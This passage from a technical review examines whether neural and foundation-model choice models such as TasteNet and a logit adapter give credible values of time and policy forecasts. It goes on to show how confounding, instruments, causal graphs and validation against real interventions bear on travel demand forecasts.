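Han and colleagues applied their constrained model to 10,692 choices from the Swissmetro survey. They let all seven coefficients on times, waiting intervals, seats and constants depend on a traveller's age, income, luggage and other traits. They compared it with three logit models, the fullest of which included every product of a trait and an attribute.

| | Fullest logit | TasteNet | Difference |
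|---|---|---|---|
| Test choices predicted correctly | 67.8% | 70.3% | +2.5 points |
| Average value of time, train (francs per hour) | 111 | 140 | +26% |
| Average value of time, Swissmetro (francs per hour) | 90 | 106 | +17% |
| Average value of time, car (francs per hour) | 81 | 101 | +24% |

Han and colleagues say they trust TasteNet's values because it predicts better, and because in their simulation the model that predicted well also estimated tastes accurately. This is weak evidence that the values are accurate.

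The gain in accuracy is about 40 choices out of 1,604, and some of it may come from recognising individual respondents. Each respondent made nine choices, and the team split the choices at random, so nearly everyone in the test data also appears in the training data. Yingshuo Wang's team found that the foundation model Mitra predicted 77.7% of Swissmetro choices correctly with a random split, but only 69.8% when no respondent appeared in both parts. The plain logit's accuracy did not fall. Wang's team did not repeat this test for TasteNet, whose 80 hidden units could also learn the habits of particular respondents from their traits.

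The higher values of time may also be partly an artefact of restricting the model twice. Han's team set the cost coefficient to −1 for everyone, so that each time coefficient, with its sign reversed, is a value of time. The paper's formulas also fix the size of the unseen part of utility, although a logit normally needs only one of these restrictions.

When a better model explains more of people's choices and leaves less noise, all its coefficients should grow in proportion, say from −1 to −1.25 for cost and from −1.5 to −1.875 for time, and the value of time should stay at 1.5. If the analyst holds the cost coefficient at −1, only the time coefficient can grow, and travellers appear to value time more although their tastes are the same. In the paper, the average values for train and car rise with each more accurate model, from the simplest logit to TasteNet. The simulation could not expose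 this problem because the true cost coefficient there was also −1.

A second application of TasteNet to the same survey produced a lower value of time than a logit, not a higher one. Yingshuo Wang's team found that TasteNet predicted 70.2% of choices correctly, 6.6 percentage points more than their logit, but its median value of time was 73.8 francs an hour, compared with the logit's 91.6. The two teams used different logits, and the first reported averages while Wang's reported medians, so the figures don't strictly contradict each other. Still, if better prediction were a reason to trust TasteNet's values, it would support raising the estimate in one study and lowering it in the other.

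The answers for individuals are even less settled. For the whole population, TasteNet and the fullest logit give similar elasticities of the Swissmetro's share with respect to its travel time, −0.437 and −0.41. For individual choices, their elasticities differ by 0.23 on average, more than half the size of either population figure. Both sets are credible by the definition of Han and colleagues, who concede that credibility depends on expert judgement when the truth is unknown.

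### A logit with a correction added

Yingshuo Wang's team proposed a different compromise after their audit found that Mitra often responded wrongly to costs. They fit a model in two stages. The first is an ordinary logit whose time and cost coefficients can only be negative. They then freeze those coefficients and train a correction based on a foundation model's predictions. The utility of option k is

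V_k = (logit utility of k) + α × log(q_k) + g_k(q)

Here q_k is the foundation model's probability for the option, q is the full list of its probabilities, α is a number learned during training, and g is a small network.

On the Swissmetro survey, this adapter predicted 76.6% of choices correctly, compared with 63.7% for the logit alone and 77.7% for Mitra. Demand fell as cost rose in every case. The value of time was 79.7 francs an hour, exactly the same as in the logit.

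Freezing the coefficients matters because the foundation model takes cost as an input, so its predictions contain information about cost. If both parts were trained together, the correction could take over the effect of cost, as in a hybrid model whose two parts share variables. In the second paper, Yingshuo Wang's team found that joint training made the cost coefficient 2.8 to 4.3 times smaller on the travel datasets.

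They also tried adding only log(q_k) to a logit and fitting everything at once. With the foundation model TabPFN, this model predicted 76.2% of Swissmetro choices correctly, slightly more than the adapter. But in nine of ten runs its cost coefficient reached zero, which leaves the value of time undefined. Oon and colleagues take a similar precaution in DeepLogit by fixing coefficients from a logit inside a larger network.

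The guarantee also depends on how the analyst simulates a change. To simulate a new price, the team changes it in the logit part but keeps the foundation model's original predictions, so the correction stays the same. A franc then has exactly the same effect on utility as in the plain logit.

Suppose the correction adds 2.5 to the car's utility for the commuter in the toll example, raising the probability of driving from 42.6% to 90.0%. The toll still lowers the car's utility by 0.4, and the value of time is still 25 cents a minute. The toll now reduces the probability to 85.8%, a drop of 4.2 percentage points compared with 9.4 in the logit, because the probability changes less when someone is nearly certain to drive. Even if the foundation model had learned that commuters resent paying more than 9 dollars, the adapter would not use that knowledge to predict the toll's effect.

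The second paper describes the guarantee as its main contribution and says that the foundation model improves accuracy only on observed choices. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in an option's predicted share when that option's price rises by 10%.

| Option with the higher price | Logit | Adapter with Mitra | Mitra alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss train | −0.41 | −0.20 | −1.89 |
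| Swissmetro | −1.56 | −0.94 | −6.33 |
| Swiss car | −1.10 | −0.64 | −1.27 |
| London public transport | −0.33 | −0.27 | −0.06 |
| London driving | −0.29 | −0.23 | +0.98 |

The team also tried letting the foundation model respond to the new price. The adapter's response on the Swissmetro survey then became 2.6 to 8.3 times as large, close to that of the foundation model alone. Typical values of time differed from the logit's by 10% to 38%, and a few by more than 1,000%. In eight of ten runs, the adapter predicted that raising the cost of driving in London would lead more people to drive. An analyst can also let the foundation model respond partially, but the team has no tested rule for choosing how much.

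Nobody raised these prices, so we don't know which column is closest to the truth. The adapter's high accuracy doesn't help us decide, because it comes mostly from the correction, while the price response comes from the logit. In the second paper, the gain in accuracy on the Swissmetro survey was 11 to 13 percentage points with a random split, but only about 6 to 7 when the test respondents were new.

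The adapter also keeps any mistakes in the logit. The first paper's logit put the value of time for Swissmetro at 79.7 francs an hour, and the second paper's put it at 91.6. For public transport in London, the estimate rose from 1.76 to 19.8 pounds an hour after the team used all 81,086 trips instead of a sample of 10,000 and fitted the logit until its estimates had fully converged. The adapter would have preserved either figure exactly. The value of time is therefore "guaranteed" only to match the logit's, which may be wrong by a factor of ten.

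### What a constraint can hide

One objection to all of these methods is that a constraint only reproduces what the analyst assumed. If a coefficient is constrained to be negative, a negative estimate is not a discovery, and the analyst can't tell from the fitted model whether the assumption was wrong.

The usual reply is that a constraint loses nothing useful if it rules out only predictions that planners would ignore, such as a prediction that a toll will attract drivers. *Machine Learning Meets Microeconomics* (2017) observes that choice modellers are very unlikely to use a model that doesn't comply with economic theory. A constraint on direction also leaves the data to determine the size of the response, which planners usually need.

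This reply is right about answers that would have been ignored anyway, but a constraint can also make an obviously wrong answer look acceptable. For example, when a survey doesn't record that expensive trains are more comfortable, an unconstrained cost coefficient may come out positive, and the analyst can tell that something is missing. With a constraint, the coefficient may stop just below zero, and the model then passes every check on the direction of effects while predicting that fares hardly matter. Something like this happens in both the ReLU version of TasteNet and the logit with log(q_k), where some cost effects are zero instead of having the wrong sign. An analyst should therefore count how many coefficients end up at their limit.

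Prior knowledge is also weakest for individuals, the level at which Han and colleagues want to apply it. Feng and colleagues note that economists regard it as a law of markets that demand falls as price rises, but that individuals may behave irrationally. This is one reason they prefer a penalty, which allows some travellers to break the rule.

They also suggest that needing a strong penalty to predict well may mean that people don't behave as assumed. The opposite seems more natural: the assumption probably helps if a stronger penalty improves predictions for new people, and may be false if it makes them worse. In their small-sample tests, the penalty improved the log-likelihood by about 1.7%, which is modest evidence that the assumption was sound.

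Salvadé and Hillel twice found that the London data conflicted with their assumptions. They expected each extra minute of travel to matter less on a long trip than on a short one. The bus and rail data did not support this, so they reversed the constraint. For cycling, the unconstrained curve conflicted with the theory that a longer trip is always less attractive, but they kept the constraint. They may have been right, since the curve could reflect noise or missing variables. However, some people cycle for exercise and might prefer a longer ride, and a model that rules this out can't provide evidence for it.

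## When the what-if question is about cause and effect

Constraints can remove implausible answers, but a plausible answer can still be wrong. Suppose each extra dollar of price comes with extra comfort worth 0.10 of utility, and the survey doesn't record comfort. The true cost coefficient is still −0.20, but a trip that costs a dollar more has a utility only 0.10 lower, because the extra comfort offsets half the effect of the higher price. A logit model fitted to these trips will therefore estimate a cost coefficient of −0.10.

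Suppose also that comfort adds nothing at the commuter's current prices, 8 dollars by car and 4 by train. With suitable constants for car and train, the fitted model gives the correct probability of driving before the toll, 42.6%. It predicts that the 2-dollar toll would reduce this to 37.8%. But a toll makes driving more expensive without making it more comfortable, so the true probability would be 33.2%. Among a thousand identical commuters, the model predicts 48 fewer drivers, about half the true reduction of 94.

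Checking the signs or the fit would not reveal this error. The cost coefficient is already negative, so constraining its sign would not change it. Because comfort follows price exactly in this example, the model gives the right probability for every trip in the survey and for new trips like them. Its estimated value of time is 30 dollars an hour, twice the true value but well within the range of published estimates. A neural network with unlimited data would learn the same probabilities in each of a hundred training runs.

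### Seeing a price and setting it

Comfort is a confounder here, meaning that it affects both the price and the choice. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that distinguishes observing a price from setting it. P(drive | cost = 10) is the probability of driving among commuters whose drive happens to cost 10 dollars. P(drive | do(cost = 10)) is the probability of driving if somebody sets the cost to 10 dollars. The model correctly estimates the first, which is 37.8% in the example, but the planner asked for the second, which is 33.2%. The first is higher because drives that already cost 10 dollars are more comfortable.

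Brathwaite and Walker (2017), in *Causal Inference in Travel Demand Modeling (and the lack thereof)*, argue that travel modellers routinely estimate outcomes for people who already behave a certain way and use them as if they were the outcomes of making people behave that way. They illustrate the difference with cycling. People who cycle to work at least three times a week probably also cycle a lot for fun, because many of them are keen cyclists. If a trial made a random group of people cycle to work that often, they would probably cycle less for fun than those who chose to.

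Travel times have the same problem as prices. Brathwaite looked for a home within three miles of work because he enjoys cycling, so his short cycling time is partly a result of his taste for cycling. A model that treats travel time only as a cause of cycling will overestimate how many people would cycle if their trips became shorter.

A model that predicts well from observed values can be noticeably wrong about what happens when someone sets a value. Aboutaleb and colleagues repeat an example from the economist Susan Athey, in which hotels raise their prices in peak season, when they are full. A model trained on prices and occupancy would predict that a luxury tax fills hotels by raising prices. Seeing a price and setting it lead to the same prediction only if nothing that affects the price also affects occupancy by another route. *Amortized Counterfactual Prediction with Graph Neural Networks*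 (2026) includes a small demonstration on simulated data, in which the two kinds of prediction matched on every dataset except the two where the researchers changed a variable that had a cause of its own.

Lipton describes a model from work by Caruana and others in 2015 that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia. It predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma than for other patients. The pattern in the records was real, because asthma patients received more aggressive treatment and fewer of them died. But if a hospital used the model to decide who needs care most urgently, asthma patients would get less aggressive treatment, and the prediction would stop being true.

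Treatment plays the same role here as comfort does in the toll example. A doctor who noticed that asthma lowered the predicted risk would at least be suspicious, because that contradicts medical knowledge, but a planner would have no similar reason to doubt a cost coefficient of −0.10.

### What can close the gap

If the survey recorded comfort, the analyst could compare trips that are equally comfortable but differ in price. Provided nothing else is missing,

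P(drive | do(cost = 10)) = average over comfort levels of P(drive | cost = 10, comfort)

where each level counts in proportion to how common it is. This requires some trips with the same comfort and different prices. There are none in the example, so even a perfect record of comfort would not help.

Adding every available variable isn't safe either, because some variables increase the bias, as Brathwaite and Walker point out. Suppose higher train fares lead some people to buy a car. A model that holds car ownership fixed will leave out these new drivers, so it will underestimate the total effect of fares.

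To decide which variables to include, an analyst can draw a causal graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. In the toll example, arrows run from comfort to price, from comfort to choice and from price to choice. The analyst can then use Pearl's rules to determine whether the available data can answer the question and which variables to hold fixed. But the graph is an assumption. Brathwaite and Walker recommend testing what it implies about the data, for instance that two variables should be unrelated. A failed test shows that the graph is wrong, but the graph may still be wrong if it passes every test.

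When the confounder is missing from the data, economists often look for an instrument, a variable that changes the price but has no other connection to the choice. Suppose some routes carry a surcharge that has nothing to do with comfort. The analyst first predicts each price from the surcharge. The part of the price that the surcharge doesn't predict contains all of comfort's effect on the price, so the analyst adds that part to the choice model as an extra variable, which economists call a control function. In the toll example, its coefficient is +0.10, and the price gets its true coefficient of −0.20.

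*Fighting discrimination with reputation* (2026) applies this method to BlaBlaCar, a platform where drivers sell spare seats. The platform automatically creates offers for parts of a driver's route and charges more per kilometre for them than the driver usually does. Passengers see these offers in the same format as any other, so the extra charge can serve as an instrument. It would be a poor instrument if the automatic stops were less convenient in ways that passengers notice but that are missing from the data.

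Estimates from real car sales show a bias like the one in the toll forecast. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), a set of lecture notes, reproduces a well-known logit estimate of −0.089 for the effect of price on demand. *Testing for Endogeneity* (2026) allows for a link between a car's price and its unrecorded qualities, and estimates −0.14. Both estimates have the expected sign, but the corrected effect is more than 50% larger.

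Good instruments are rare. Brathwaite and Walker quote Philip Wright, who introduced the method to economics, as fearing that they are hard to find, especially for demand. Setting prices at random is more dependable. *Prediction-Assisted Pricing and Admission for LLM APIs with Stochastic Token Consumption* (2026) says that past sales records are usually insufficient because sellers chose prices according to how much users valued the product. It recommends at least one period of random prices. Transport agencies could similarly send random discounts to smart cards. Surveys about hypothetical trips also let researchers choose the prices, but people may not do what they say they would.

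### A policy changes several things at once

Even the correct cost coefficient may not be enough to predict what a toll will do. If the toll reduces traffic, the remaining drivers will have a faster trip. Suppose the drive takes 27 minutes instead of 30. With the true coefficients, the car's utility is −3.35 and the probability of driving is 36.6%, rather than the 33.2% predicted for a 30-minute drive. To account for the change in travel time, the planner needs a traffic model as well as a choice model.

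Brathwaite and Walker recommend describing a policy by the variables it changes, because this makes it possible to forecast the effects of a policy nobody has tried. For example, a city considering a cycle lane on one avenue has no data on that lane. It can instead use the percentage of streets with cycle lanes between each person's home and workplace, which already varies from person to person. The forecast then depends on the assumption that the lane affects people only through that percentage. Each variable in the description may also have its own confounders.

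A similar problem arises when an analyst changes a traveller's traits. *Neural-Bayesian Structure Learning for Discrete Choice Modeling*, by Hyunsoo Yun and others (August 2026), argues that logit models and hybrids such as TasteNet treat these traits as parallel inputs. If an analyst raises someone's income in the model, the person's car ownership stays the same unless the analyst changes that too, although a richer person may buy a car in reality. Holding car ownership fixed is reasonable for a forecast of next week, but less so for the next ten years.

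Yun's team therefore trains a causal graph of the traits together with the choice model. They rule out impossible arrows in advance, such as any arrow into gender, and use a penalty to prevent loops. They keep ten versions of the graph during training to represent uncertainty about it. The choice is outside the graph, and a logit formula connects it to the traits, prices and travel times.

The simulation sets one trait to a new value and ignores the arrows leading into it in the causal graph. It then updates the traits further along the arrows, one after another. A numerical trait shifts by the amount the graph predicts, so a person who was above average for their circumstances remains so. For a yes-or-no trait, the simulation draws a new value at random, using the probability the graph now implies. The model then recalculates the choice probabilities and averages them over many draws.

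The team used two datasets. In Seoul, 863 commuters each made six hypothetical choices between bus, subway and an on-demand transit service. The London data contain 81,086 real trips. The new model predicted 58.4% of choices correctly in Seoul and 74.2% in London, within about one percentage point of both a logit and an ordinary neural network. Its forecasts sometimes differed from the logit's by much more. The table shows predicted changes, in percentage points, in the share of one way of travelling.

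| Change | Share affected | Logit | Model with graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul: people aged 50 or over give up driving licences | Subway | −0.23 | +0.53 |
| Seoul: the same change | Bus | +0.87 | +0.47 |
| London: people aged 70 or over give up driving licences | Driving | −0.75 | −1.38 |
| London: travellers are ten years older | Driving | +0.43 | +2.69 |
| Seoul: on-demand fares fall by 20% | On-demand service | +9.51 | +9.79 |
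| London: public transport is free | Public transport | +0.70 | +1.84 |

In the first row, the two models predict opposite changes in subway ridership. The graph has a strong arrow from holding a licence to owning a car, so when people give up their licences, many lose their cars too. Car ownership falls by 1.215 standard deviations, or about 55 percentage points by the survey's figures. That seems too much, because the model learned this relationship by comparing people with and without licences, and many of those without one may never have driven. Someone who stops driving at 65 may well keep the car for a spouse.

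The London graph contains an odder arrow, from holding a licence to having an age-based fare discount. Yun's team acknowledges that a licence doesn't determine who gets the discount, and interprets the arrow as a statistical dependency instead of a causal rule. But the simulation follows it like any other arrow, so a simulated person who gives up a licence becomes more likely to have the discount.

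The method also can't correct the biased toll forecast. Fares and travel times are outside the graph, so the graph doesn't affect the last two rows. The larger effect of free public transport in London comes from the model's more flexible utility formula. The causal interpretation assumes that the data include every common cause of the traits, and a missing variable like comfort would still bias the price response. For London, the team had to drop the fuel cost of driving because its correlation with distance was 0.97, so this model can't forecast the effect of a fuel tax. They haven't yet compared any of the forecasts with the outcome of a real change.

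### When the policy changes how people decide

People may also change their behaviour because they know a policy is in force. In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas made this argument about models of the whole economy. People base their decisions partly on what they expect a government to do, so a relationship estimated under one policy may not hold under another.

Even a randomised experiment may not solve this problem. Suppose a city raises the price of driving for a randomly chosen group of commuters for one week. The experiment measures the effect of a temporary increase, which most people will put up with. A permanent toll could have a much larger effect, because it gives people a reason to move closer to work or sell their car.

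People may also respond to the model itself. Lipton gives the example of credit scores, which are supposed to predict whether borrowers will repay. A borrower can improve their score by asking for higher credit limits and spending no more than before, which doesn't make them any more able to repay. As more people do this, the score predicts repayment less well.

Economists usually respond to Lucas by trying to model what should stay the same under any policy, such as people's preferences, and then calculating what they would do under new rules. Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, describe an early test of this approach by Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise. In 1982, a firm changed its pension plan to offer workers over 55 a bonus for retiring. A model of workers planning ahead, fitted to earlier data, forecast the number of departures better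 than a simpler statistical model. But in Keane and Wolpin's test on young men's careers, a model of this kind forecast white-collar employment better and blue-collar employment worse.

### Comparing forecasts with real changes

Testing a model on held-back survey trips doesn't show whether its answer about cause and effect is right, because those trips contain the same link between price and comfort. Brathwaite and Walker recommend testing models on data collected after a real change, as McFadden did with his forecast for San Francisco's new railway. A transport strike or a new parking charge can also provide such a test.

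The toll example shows how such a test could mislead. If the toll again shortens the drive to 27 minutes, 36.6% of commuters drive. With only the price changed, the biased model predicts 37.8%. In a survey of 1,000 commuters, a difference of 1.2 points could easily be chance, so the model would seem to pass. If the planner also enters the new driving time, the model predicts 41.3% and the error becomes obvious. A fair test therefore has to include everything the policy changed.

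Todd and Wolpin could test their model's forecasts against a randomised trial. In 1998, Mexico's PROGRESA programme began paying poor rural families whose children attended school. The government had randomly assigned 320 villages to the programme and 186 to a comparison group. In the model, parents decide whether to have another child and whether each child goes to school, works or stays at home. Todd and Wolpin fitted it only to families who had not received the subsidy, then forecast the subsidy's effects.

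They could do this because children's wages varied. A child at school gives up a wage, so school costs a family more where children can earn more. They used families' responses to these wage differences to infer how families would respond to being paid for attendance. This inference assumes that a peso of subsidy affects a family in the same way as a peso of a child's earnings. Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago built a rival model that allows the two effects to differ, but they had to fit it to data from after the programme began.

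For children aged 12 to 15 in the subsidised villages, the model's forecast attendance rates were within a percentage point of the actual rates, about 75% for girls and 77% for boys. Predicting the effect of the subsidy is a harder test. For girls, the model predicted an increase of 10.1 points in one comparison, and the experimental estimates ranged from 7.9 to 10.3. It predicted a similar increase for boys, but the experimental effects were smaller and mostly not statistically significant.

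The model could be right about boys' attendance and wrong about the subsidy's effect on it because it made two errors that roughly cancelled. It tended to predict attendance without the subsidy a few points too low, and it probably overestimated the subsidy's effect on boys. For children who were behind in school but had finished sixth grade, the errors didn't cancel, and the forecasts were too high by 7.2 points for girls and 8.4 for boys.

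Todd and Wolpin then used the model for a question the trial couldn't answer. They predicted that moving the money for younger children to children in sixth grade and above would increase the gain in schooling by about a quarter at the same cost. The success with girls gives some support to this prediction, but nobody tested the new schedule.

Companies that run online experiments can repeat such comparisons often. *Post Launch Evaluation of Policies in a High-Dimensional Setting* (2025) predicts what would have happened to customers without a change, uses those predictions to estimate the change's effect, and compares the estimates with results from randomised experiments. In one case, the predictions implied an effect where the experiment had found no significant one. The method can also be tested on customers who experienced no change, because any effect it finds there must be an error.

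Biologists have run a large test of this kind on neural networks, using experiments that switch genes on or off in a cell and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested how well seven networks predicted these changes. Five were foundation models, trained in advance on data from many cells.

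One dataset contained experiments on 100 single genes and 124 pairs. The team gave the networks all the single-gene results and half of the pairs, then had the networks predict the other half, repeating this with five random splits. The simplest useful comparison method added the separate effects of the two genes in a pair. If one raises a third gene's activity by 0.4 on a logarithmic scale and the other raises it by 0.3, this method predicts 0.7 for the pair. All seven networks had substantially larger errors than this method. They were also no better at finding pairs with surprising joint effects than a method that always predicted no change.

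When predicting the effect of altering a single gene they had not seen altered, none of the networks tested consistently beat a simple linear model, or even the average result of the other experiments. Confounding isn't the obvious explanation, because the team had trained the networks further on real interventions before testing them.

Later results are more mixed. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) presents a network that predicted the effects of altering two genes better than the foundation models did, although simple addition remained competitive. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review, notes that foundation models do better on some newer measures and describes the question as unsettled. In *Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* (2026), the models best at organising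 undisturbed cells were not necessarily best at predicting the effects of an intervention.

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also tried training their linear model in advance with information from two sources. Foundation models trained on ordinary cells helped only slightly, while other gene-altering experiments helped much more, even though for two of the three datasets those experiments used a different type of cell. With information from these experiments, the linear model consistently beat every other method. If the same is true of travel, a planner would learn more about a toll from records of past price changes, even in another city, than from a much larger survey of ordinary trips.
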